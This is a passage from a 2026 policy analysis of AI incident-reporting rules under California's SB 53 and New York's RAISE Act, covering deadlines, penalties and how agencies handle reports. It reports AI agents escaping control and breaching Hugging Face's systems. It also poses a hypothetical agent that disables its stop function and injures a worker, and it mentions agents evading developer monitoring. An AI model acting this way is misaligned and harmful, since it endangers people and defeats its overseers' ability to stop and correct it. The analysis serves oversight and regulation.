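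OpenAI is not known to have said that the breach was reportable or that it filed a report under SB 53. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but contacting authorities is not the same as filing an incident report with Cal OES. New York's RAISE Act could not have required a report because its duties had not yet begun.

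Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach because it had several grounds for reporting. The breach does fit the types of event listed in the bill, since the agents did things no user had asked for and OpenAI's controls failed. SB 1047 would still have required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised some of the same objections. But it could not have objected that the agents broke the rules without deceiving anyone, because SB 1047 did not require deception.

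On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach. The claims that Xinhua and the Associated Press describe rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older and broader than SB 53. OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked that California's SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to SB 53.

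OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

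The main change from the present definition is the word "could", because an incident would no longer have to cause harm to count. The Hugging Face breach would clearly be a serious incident under that wording, and no one would need to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or how much the risk of catastrophe had risen. The proposal is otherwise narrow, and would not cover stolen weights, a universal jailbreak or an agent that disables its developer's monitoring without attacking anyone else. The Next Web describes a duty to monitor for these incidents, and a legislature adopting the idea would need to state just as plainly that developers must report them.

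Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 but welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps to have OpenAI say so. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for rules that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

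The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported then that it might be too late. No amendment appears to have followed in 2026. In September Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, and in November he released its recommendations. They include wider incident reporting and, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a much shorter deadline than the present 15 days. This implies that the original reporting rule was still in force.

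The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts on them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January.

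### A narrow start or a record of near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, like many of the mistakes that pilots describe to NASA. Most near misses involving AI are not reportable under SB 53.

The working group wanted to start narrow to get consistent reports and less noise, and those reasons support that choice. A narrow definition also protects developers from uncertainty. Whether an event nearly caused a disaster is a matter of judgement, unlike the factual question of whether somebody was injured. A company that could be penalized for judging wrongly might report everything, producing the noise the working group wanted to avoid.

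These reasons are persuasive for jailbreaks. Many people look for them, several people may find the same one, and most of those found will never contribute to a serious injury. A duty to report every jailbreak to an emergency office would probably make the few that matter harder to notice.

The reasons for requiring harm are much weaker for stolen weights. Such thefts should be rare, and any of them would be serious. The requirement doesn't make the rule clearer, because a developer will usually know that someone has copied its weights long before it knows whether anyone was injured as a result. Removing the words about death and injury would make the rule wider and easier to follow.

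The injury requirement is harder to drop for loss of control, because the undefined term might then cover every agent that deletes the wrong file or continues after an instruction to stop. The legislature would need another way to separate serious events from trivial ones. OpenAI's proposal offers a yes-or-no test, which is whether the agent bypassed an outsider's security. A second test could cover agents that disable their developer's monitoring, with or without deception.

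Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit gives some idea of how many reports a wider definition might produce. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed 27 of them. The incidents may vary greatly in seriousness. But if each of the roughly five to eight companies covered by SB 53 had 80 incidents to report, Cal OES would receive between 400 and 640 reports, a substantial but manageable amount of work for a small team.

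Those figures also show that the present definition misses some incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those either. If companies choose which near misses to publish, the state learns the most about incidents at the most open companies. Arnold and Llerena add that these companies then face more scrutiny than competitors that stay silent, which discourages openness.

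Their broader objection is that SB 53's definition requires a report only when the developer already knows what an investigation would need to find out. A developer often cannot tell whether a model was being deceptive, or whether an incident reveals a higher risk of catastrophe, until someone has investigated, and reports are supposed to start that investigation. The provisions on harm are weak for a different reason. The government will hear about an AI disaster with more than 50 victims even if the developer doesn't report it.

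Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on how much an event could teach the government or the public about risk. Surprising behaviour, signs of advanced biological or hacking abilities, and failures of safety or security measures could all qualify. Since SB 53 requires little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, they argue that the state could reasonably collect reports on a wider range of events and keep the narrow definition for more demanding disclosures. Their test would cover far more near misses, but on its own it is no clearer than the condition they criticise, because two companies could easily disagree about whether the same behaviour was surprising. Arnold and Llerena accept that an agency would need the power to write and revise detailed rules, and their proposal depends heavily on how well the agency does this.

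SB 53 has one other channel through which developers might report near misses. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. An escape during testing might well appear in such a summary. However, Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company only has to share information when it carries out an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has a reason to assess less, or less thoroughly.

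The strongest objection to SB 53's narrow start is that the definition of a reportable incident is hard to expand. The working group had paired its advice to start narrow with regular review of the criteria, which made the advice sensible. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions that decide which models and companies fall under the law, not "critical safety incident". Cal OES can adopt regulations that let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, but SB 53 gives it no power to add a new kind of incident. Even a modest change to the definition therefore needs a new law.

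Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who both worked on the California report that gave the original advice, now want the state to receive more information. With Ziosi and ten others, they wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" and expect incidents such as unauthorised access to outside databases to become more frequent and more serious. In their summary, they write that California will need to "ensure that sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government".

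That sentence supports change but doesn't specify what kind. The state could get more information by requiring fuller reports on the same few events, or by widening the definition to include near misses. Requiring fuller reports would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because Cal OES concluded that OpenAI did not have to file one.

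## Who must report, how quickly, and what happens if they do not

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York's RAISE Act gives the developer 72 hours to report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office). Both duties apply to every frontier developer, but in both states only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to report, and only if the Attorney General sues.

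### What California requires

The 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", but the California Legislature did not define discovery. A developer might learn of an event on a Monday and need another week to establish that it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The developer would want to count from the end of that week, while the Attorney General could argue that the period began on Monday.

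The report itself is short. It must include:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain description of it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The developer does not have to name the model, count the injured, explain the cause or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. The reasons are probably the hardest item to write, because the developer must match the event to the legal definition, sometimes before its own investigation has finished. It may amend the report if it learns more, which makes an early, incomplete report less risky, but it does not have to. If a developer reported one injury and learned a month later that the same incident had hurt ten other people, SB 53 would not clearly require it to tell Cal OES.

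The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four items and also allows amended reports. New York's DFS office has the power to write regulations and may consider requiring more information after an incident. Cal OES has no comparable power to ask for more than the four items.

SB 53 also encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models, those below the computing threshold, which could matter for distilled models. The provision does not cover companies that make only smaller models. New York's legislators left it out.

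### The 24-hour rule

Both states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident puts somebody at imminent risk of being killed or seriously hurt, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be a law enforcement or public safety agency. The right authority depends on the incident. For example, the developer might call the public health department if a model had helped somebody make a pathogen, or the FBI if an agent were attacking a hospital's computers.

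The 24-hour rule applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, and the developer learns that they plan to use the model in an attack the next day. Nobody has been hurt yet, so the theft does not meet the definition and the rule does not apply. Neither law would require the developer to call the police, though almost any company would.

SB 53 also leaves unclear whether the urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary report. In its September analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that developers must report within 15 days "unless the incident presents an imminent threat", in which case they have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. That wording suggests that the disclosure does replace the report. If so, a developer could satisfy the law by telling only a local police force,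 and Cal OES might never receive a report about the most dangerous incidents.

For an urgent incident, a developer probably owes both the 24-hour report and the 15-day report to Cal OES. SB 53 requires a report to Cal OES about "any critical safety incident", and the 24-hour rule does not exempt urgent ones. But the 15-day rule applies "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so a developer has some room to argue that the 24-hour report is enough. New York's text has the same ambiguity.

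### When New York's clock starts

Summaries of New York's law disagree about what starts the 72-hour reporting period. According to *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the period starts when the developer forms a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. In the memo she issued when she signed the bill, Governor Hochul wrote that it starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred.

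The enacted RAISE Act requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of either determining that it has occurred or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a reference page for the insurance industry, reproduce the full wording.

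The text does not specify which date the deadline runs from when the two differ. A court would probably count from the earlier date, which will usually be the date of reasonable belief, since a company rarely concludes that something has happened before it has good grounds to believe it. A developer might argue that the word "or" lets it choose the later date, but it could then extend its deadline by putting off its determination, which would make the reasonable-belief clause pointless.

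Reasonable belief depends on what the developer knew, so a company whose engineers had seen clear evidence of an incident could not delay the deadline by describing the matter as still under review. New York's text leaves open whose knowledge counts. An engineer may see the evidence days before anyone on the legal team does, so a cautious company would count from when the engineer saw it.

### All frontier developers or only large ones

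SB 53 imposes the reporting duty on "a frontier developer", with no revenue test, and New York's final text uses the same term. The Assembly committee's September analysis of SB 53 likewise describes reports from any frontier developer, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) wrote in its summary that large frontier developers must report incidents within 15 days.

The mistake is easy to make because SB 53's official title refers to "large developers", and in July 2025 the California Assembly still described the bill as one for the largest developers of the most powerful models. The September amendments added a separate class of smaller frontier developers. The penalty clause also applies only to large developers, so a lawyer advising clients about fines could reasonably ignore smaller ones.

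New York's duty grew in the same way. According to the National Law Review, the June 2025 RAISE text required only a "large developer" to report, to both the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The chapter amendment therefore extended the duty to more companies but reduced the kinds of event they had to report. Under the final text, a start-up with a frontier model and little revenue would have to report a critical safety incident to New York.

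### How New York kept 72 hours

The 72-hour deadline predates both laws. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report, and New York's legislators put the same deadline in the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act. Under that text, the 72 hours already began when the developer learned of an incident or of facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had occurred. When Senator Wiener added incident reporting to SB 53 in July 2025, he chose 15 days instead.

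Hochul first offered the sponsors SB 53's text, which would have given New York California's 15-day reporting deadline, but they won back the shorter deadline before she signed the bill in December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces her signing memo, in which she wrote that developers would report within 72 hours of having "made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred.

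A deadline that ran only from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred would have been much weaker than it sounded, because the developer could have investigated for a month before making that determination. The reasonable-belief test had returned by January 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists it as one of the differences from California's law. The sponsors may have had the test restored after the memo, or Hochul may have summarised the deal loosely.

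A report written after three days will contain more guesses than one written after two weeks, though the option to amend it reduces this problem. Fifteen days seems hard to justify for a system whose stated purpose is to inform public authorities promptly, particularly when an AI agent can copy itself or attack another company within hours. Newsom's review also recommended shortening the deadline.

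### One incident under both deadlines

Suppose that in March 2027 a factory uses an AI agent built on a frontier model to operate its machinery. The agent keeps a machine running after staff tell it to stop, and a worker breaks her hand. If the agent has escaped human control, both states require the developer to report the incident as a loss of control that caused bodily injury. The developer needs time to find out whether the agent did escape control.

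| Date in 2027 | What the developer learns | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 9 a.m. | The factory reports the injury, and the developer suspects a faulty switch | Probably no deadline yet | Probably no deadline yet |
| Tuesday 2 March, 3 p.m. | Logs show that the agent received the order to stop and disabled the stop function | The 72 hours begin | The 15 days arguably begin |
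| Friday 5 March, 3 p.m. | | Report due | |
| Tuesday 9 March, noon | An internal review concludes that the agent escaped control | The deadline has already passed | The 15 days begin, if discovery means confirmation |
| Wednesday 17 March | | | Report due, counting from the logs |
| Wednesday 24 March | | | Report due, counting from the review |

New York would receive its report 12 days before California's earlier possible deadline and 19 days before the later one. If New York's 72 hours ran only from the developer's determination, the report would be due at noon on Friday 12 March, a week later than under the enacted text.

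The 24-hour rule would also apply if the agent were running similar machines elsewhere and still ignoring orders to stop. If the developer realised this when it read the logs, it would have until 3 p.m. on Wednesday 3 March to warn an appropriate authority, such as a workplace safety agency.

Because the four items are the same in both states, a developer could send one document to both offices. Many probably will, since a developer that has told New York about an incident gains little by waiting another two weeks to tell California. New York's deadline could then become the usual one for both states without any change to SB 53.

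The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how slow California's 15-day deadline can be. Cal OES concluded that the breach was not reportable. OpenAI knew by 21 July at the latest, when it announced that its models were responsible. If the breach had been reportable, then counting from that day, New York's deadline would have been 24 July and California's 5 August. By California's deadline, the public would have known about the breach for two weeks.

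A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped the state learn of the breach before OpenAI did. The California Attorney General's lawsuit over the breach, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of the loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May.

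Under New York's test, the 72 hours could begin once staff have seen the evidence, even if they fail to act on it, because the developer has then learned the facts, but a developer that never looked has learned nothing and has no deadline to meet. Both states require large frontier developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, and could penalize a developer that ignores its own published procedure. But neither state sets a minimum standard of monitoring, so a developer that watches its models less closely will have fewer incidents to report.

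### Penalties

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident in California faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document, breaks its own published safety framework or makes a prohibited false statement. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty, and Cal OES, which receives the reports, cannot impose fines.

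New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The RAISE Act explicitly gives private individuals no right to sue over violations. Large frontier developers must file a statement identifying their owners and contacts. If they fail to file it or to correct false information, the DFS office can itself fine them $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, but it cannot use this power to penalize unreported incidents.

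Legislators in both states cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they originally proposed. The September analysis of SB 53 lists the reduction from $10 million to $1 million among several changes in response to the bill's opponents. The June 2025 RAISE text set maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

| | SB 53, summer 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted | June 2025 RAISE text | Final RAISE Act |
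|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Large developers | All frontier developers | Large developers | All frontier developers |
| Deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General | Cal OES | Attorney General and homeland security division | DFS office |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
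| Who can face a penalty | Large developers | Large frontier developers | Large developers | Large frontier developers |

A company that hid three separate incidents could face up to $3 million in penalties in California and $7 million in New York. The June 2025 RAISE text would have allowed up to $70 million. A large frontier developer has, by definition, more than $500 million in annual revenue, so California's maximum fine for one unreported incident is less than 0.2% of the company's annual revenue. Reporting might also prompt an investigation or a lawsuit that costs far more than the fine. The penalty alone therefore gives a company little financial reason to report, although public exposure of a concealed incident could do it much greater damage.

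Smaller frontier developers face no penalty under either law's main enforcement clause. They still have a legal duty to report, and other laws may allow some enforcement of it. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, and SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. The Attorney General could arguably use the Unfair Competition Law against a small developer that concealed an incident, but no court has yet decided whether the law allows this.

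### The good-faith exception

Both laws bar frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. In September 2025, California's legislators added an exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, and New York copied it. The exception requires both, so an honest but unreasonable belief would not be enough.

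The ban on false statements is broad enough to cover statements in incident reports. A developer that reported an escape on time but described it as harmless when its own logs showed otherwise could face a penalty for the false statement. The exception would probably protect a developer that believed the escape was harmless after a proper check.

No such exception exists for a missing report. A developer that honestly but wrongly decides that an event is not reportable has still failed to report it. In California it could argue that it never discovered a critical safety incident, because it did not think the event was one. That defence is weaker in New York, where the test is whether the facts it had learned supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In both states the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so an honest mistake should draw a smaller penalty than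 concealment.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of December 2026, California's Attorney General does not appear to have sued any company for an SB 53 penalty. New York's Attorney General could not yet have sued over a missed report under the final RAISE Act, because the Act's duties begin in January 2027.

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and that the company said it was confident it had complied. The dispute could have tested the same penalty clause that covers unreported incidents, although it did not concern one.

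At the August hearing on the Hugging Face breach, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is partly a result of how the reporting system is designed. If Cal OES receives no reports, it cannot tell whether companies had no incidents or failed to report them, and SB 53 gives it no power to demand their records.

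Attorney General Rob Bonta used other powers to investigate OpenAI, announcing a formal investigation in September and serving a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions when the state sued on 16 November. In the complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

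The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The complaint could still include an argument based on SB 53, because a business practice can count as unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. But leaving SB 53 out would also make sense, because Cal OES had already said that the breach did not require a report, which would make a claim for failing to file one awkward.

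The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, but under the older laws the state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

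### Reporting under a federal rule instead

A developer could eventually satisfy both states by following a federal reporting rule. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The DFS office can make a similar designation in New York.

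The developer then declares to the state office that it intends to follow the federal rule. As long as it follows that rule, the state treats it as having met the state reporting duty. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks state law. This could make otherwise voluntary federal guidance enforceable, since a large developer that chose to rely on it would face state penalties for ignoring it. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

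The states differ mainly in what they receive after a developer switches to federal reporting. New York requires the developer to send the DFS office a copy of every federal report at the time of filing. California has no such requirement, and a federal rule can qualify even if it never requires a report to the state. Cal OES could therefore stop learning about incidents at every company that switched, unless federal officials passed the reports on.

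A single federal rule might not satisfy both states. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report, Cal OES could designate the rule, but the DFS office would struggle to call it equivalent to New York's 72-hour deadline.

Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal rule by December 2026, and there is no obvious candidate. Mission Local reported in September that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. At the end of that month, President Trump and the leaders of six large technology companies signed an accord on safety. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". That commitment is much less specific than a rule about what to report and when.

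### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could remove the state duties through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, even if it put nothing in their place. Substitution, by contrast, lets each state decide whether a federal rule is good enough.

California Attorney General Bonta's office counted three federal attempts to block state regulation of AI by October 2026. The Senate removed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill in July 2025. That November, Bonta joined a coalition of 36 state attorneys general in opposing a similar provision in the annual defence bill, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress* (2025). President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

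SB 53 has a clause saying that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. New York's act has no such clause, but federal law could still override it, because the Constitution gives valid federal law priority over state law. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier models and created no reporting system of its own, developers would no longer have to report incidents to Cal OES or the DFS office. Officials would have to rely on what companies chose to disclose and on what victims, journalists and employees discovered. Claims like those in Bonta's lawsuit might survive, because they rest on laws that apply to businesses generally, but that would depend on the ban's wording.

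Even without preemption, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a developer supplied a model to the military under terms that barred disclosing failures to outsiders, the developer might not have to report an incident involving that model to California. New York's act contains no similar exception.

By September 2026, Bonta and other state attorneys general from both parties had written to congressional leaders, citing the recent security incidents and urging them to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately. A federal law that set minimum requirements would let both states keep their own deadlines, while one that set uniform national rules could override them.

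## What the state does with a report

After a developer files a critical safety incident report in California, Cal OES must review it and include the incident in an anonymized annual summary. Everything else is optional, including sending the report to an agency that could act on it. New York's DFS office has wider powers and receives funding from the companies it oversees. Neither state requires anyone to warn other developers whose models may have the same fault.

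In the factory accident from the previous section, an AI agent ignored an order to stop a machine, and a worker broke her hand. Suppose the developer reports the accident to New York on 5 March 2027 and to California on 17 March.

### California's portal

Cal OES runs its portal through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the state's hub for information about cyber threats. According to the Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which links to the portal, both developers and members of the public can use the portal confidentially. It accepts reports of critical safety incidents and, from large developers, periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

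An early guide for company lawyers, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, said that Cal OES had not yet released the reporting system and advised companies to use the contact details on the office's website in the meantime.

SB 53 requires only four items in an incident report, so the developer could report the factory incident in a single paragraph. The developer would give the date, say that an agent disabled its stop function and injured a worker, explain why it considers this a loss of control, and state that the model was not in internal use. Cal OES might not learn from the report how many other factories use the same agent.

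### Review and onward sharing

SB 53 requires Cal OES to "review" developers' reports, but it sets no deadline and does not specify what a review involves, so having one official read each report carefully would probably be enough. The full section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, does not require the agency to reply to the developer, investigate the cause or check that anyone has fixed the problem.

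Cal OES or the Attorney General may then send the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". For the factory accident, the obvious choice is California's workplace safety agency, which can inspect the factory. Bommasani and colleagues recommended routing reports to specialist agencies. SB 53 allows this, but an official has to decide to do it each time.

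SB 53 requires officials who pass on a report to "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. These are risks of sharing the report, and the law does not tell officials to give equal weight to the risks of withholding it, such as a second factory accident that a warning could have prevented. An official could argue that public safety includes those risks, but the wording favours caution about sharing.

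Cal OES can send a report after weighing the risks, and it could remove sensitive details first. According to CalMatters, even the copies shared with legislators and the governor may leave out material that companies call trade secrets.

The list of recipients doesn't mention local governments, although a city's fire or police department may have to deal with the next incident. It doesn't mention other states either, since "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own.

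### What the public can learn

The California Public Records Act lets anyone ask to see government documents. SB 53 exempts incident reports from it, along with the internal-use summaries and employees' reports. There are good reasons for the exemption, since a report may describe a weakness that attackers could use, and a company that expects journalists to read its report will probably have its lawyers write it. But it also means the public can't see whether Cal OES handled a report well or acted on it at all.

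From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The enacted text requires Cal OES to send the summary to the Legislature and the governor, but not to publish it. A July 2025 amendment would have required the Attorney General to publish it. The public will probably be able to read the summary anyway, because California keeps an online register of agency reports with a space for a link to each one. In August 2026, the register (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) listed the first report as due on 1 January 2027 and showed none filed.

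Anonymity will be hard to maintain because SB 53 covers so few companies. If the report described a factory agent that disabled its stop function, anyone who had read about the accident in the news could name the developer. Cal OES might publish little more than the number of incidents of each kind, which would protect the companies but give engineers elsewhere nothing to act on.

Even a bare total would add some information. Rishi Bommasani, who is listed first on the working group's report, told CalMatters in December 2025 that his Stanford research group had studied 13 AI companies and found that only three regularly report incidents. But the total would arrive late. The factory accident would first appear in the report due on 1 January 2028, more than nine months after the developer told Cal OES about it.

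### Summaries of risk from internal use

A company may use a new model for months before releasing it, for example to write code or to help develop the next model. Outsiders know little about the model during that time, because SB 53 requires a transparency report only when the developer releases the model. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach was still unreleased.

SB 53 separately requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary every three months of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells Cal OES in writing.

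The July 2025 version of the bill required large developers to publish these assessments on their websites, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A company could remove trade secrets and security details, but it had to describe what it had removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Under the enacted law, the company instead files a summary confidentially. But the enacted law also added the three-month default, while the July text had let each company set its own schedule.

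Cal OES must also allow only staff with "a specific need to know" to access "any reports related to internal use", a phrase broad enough to include incident reports. If an agent disabled its developer's monitoring on the company's own network, fewer officials might be allowed to read about it than about the factory accident.

Confidentiality probably makes the summaries more useful to the state. A company is more likely to admit that its newest model can evade monitoring if competitors and hackers won't see the admission. But the state benefits only if somebody in government reads the summaries, and SB 53 doesn't clearly require that. The duty to review covers only incident reports. The power to send documents to other agencies covers incident reports and employees' reports, but not the summaries. On a plain reading, Cal OES could legally leave every summary unread, and if it did read one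 and found it alarming, it would have no express authority to show it to federal security officials.

New York avoids most of these problems. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the DFS office will review the risk assessments it receives and may send the summaries to other government bodies, including the state Attorney General. A developer needs the department's agreement to follow a schedule other than every three months. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the department has already issued guidance with quarterly deadlines.

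### From the Attorney General to Cal OES

The July 2025 text of SB 53 had developers report incidents to the Attorney General. His office had some relevant experience because it already ran a whistleblower hotline for reports of companies breaking the law. It had to keep callers' information confidential during the first review and refer it to the right authority. By September, the drafters had given the job to Cal OES (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

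They do not appear to have explained the change publicly. One likely reason is that Cal OES has a cybersecurity centre and a homeland security division, so it is better placed than a legal office to respond to an ongoing attack.

The other is candour. Under the July text, a developer would have described its worst failures directly to the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53 and could sue the developer. The working group had pointed to aviation, where pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because NASA cannot punish them.

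California separates incident reporting from enforcement much less than aviation does. Nothing in SB 53 stops Cal OES from giving an incident report to the Attorney General, and a developer gets no immunity for reporting. The legislature seems to have expected the Attorney General to have the reports, since the law gives him the same power as Cal OES to send them on. A developer therefore can't count on Cal OES to keep a report from the Attorney General, who enforces the law.

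The change also sent the reports to an agency without the power to investigate them. Attorney General Rob Bonta could serve subpoenas on OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, whereas Cal OES has to rely on what a developer chooses to write. If Cal OES officials find a report implausible, their best option under SB 53 is to pass it to Bonta's office.

Bommasani also told CalMatters that the law's effectiveness would depend heavily on the agencies in charge and the resources they receive. SB 53 charges developers no fee, so Cal OES has to pay for staff to do this work from the state budget.

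### New York's DFS office

New York also replaced its Attorney General as the recipient of reports, a change MultiState attributes to the aim of matching California. But New York chose its Department of Financial Services rather than its emergency agency. The department supervises banks and insurers and has long collected confidential information from companies. The new office is officially called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

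The office can write regulations, but it must first give notice and invite public comment. PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, lists follow-ups after an incident among the requirements the office could add. In the factory accident, a report written within three days could hardly explain why the agent disabled its stop function. A regulation could require the developer to report the cause and the remedy a month later.

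Large frontier developers fund the office, each paying a share of the cost of administering the act. Each must also file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years or whenever the details change. These statements give New York an official list of the large developers it oversees. Cal OES has no such list because SB 53 doesn't require registration.

New York's budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a report by the Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua. If the state recovered all of that in equal shares from five to eight companies, each would pay between $1.3 million and $2.1 million, which is more than the maximum fine for a first unreported incident.

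The act formally creates the office on 1 January 2027, but the state began preparing earlier. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul announced the hire on 21 September 2026. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, will be deputy director. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, from the local radio station WRFA, adds that existing DFS staff were already working on the act, with help from the state's technology and homeland security agencies, and that more full-time staff would follow.

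The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January to register. The state can act against those that don't, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to say how. On 17 November the Attorney General announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI laws.

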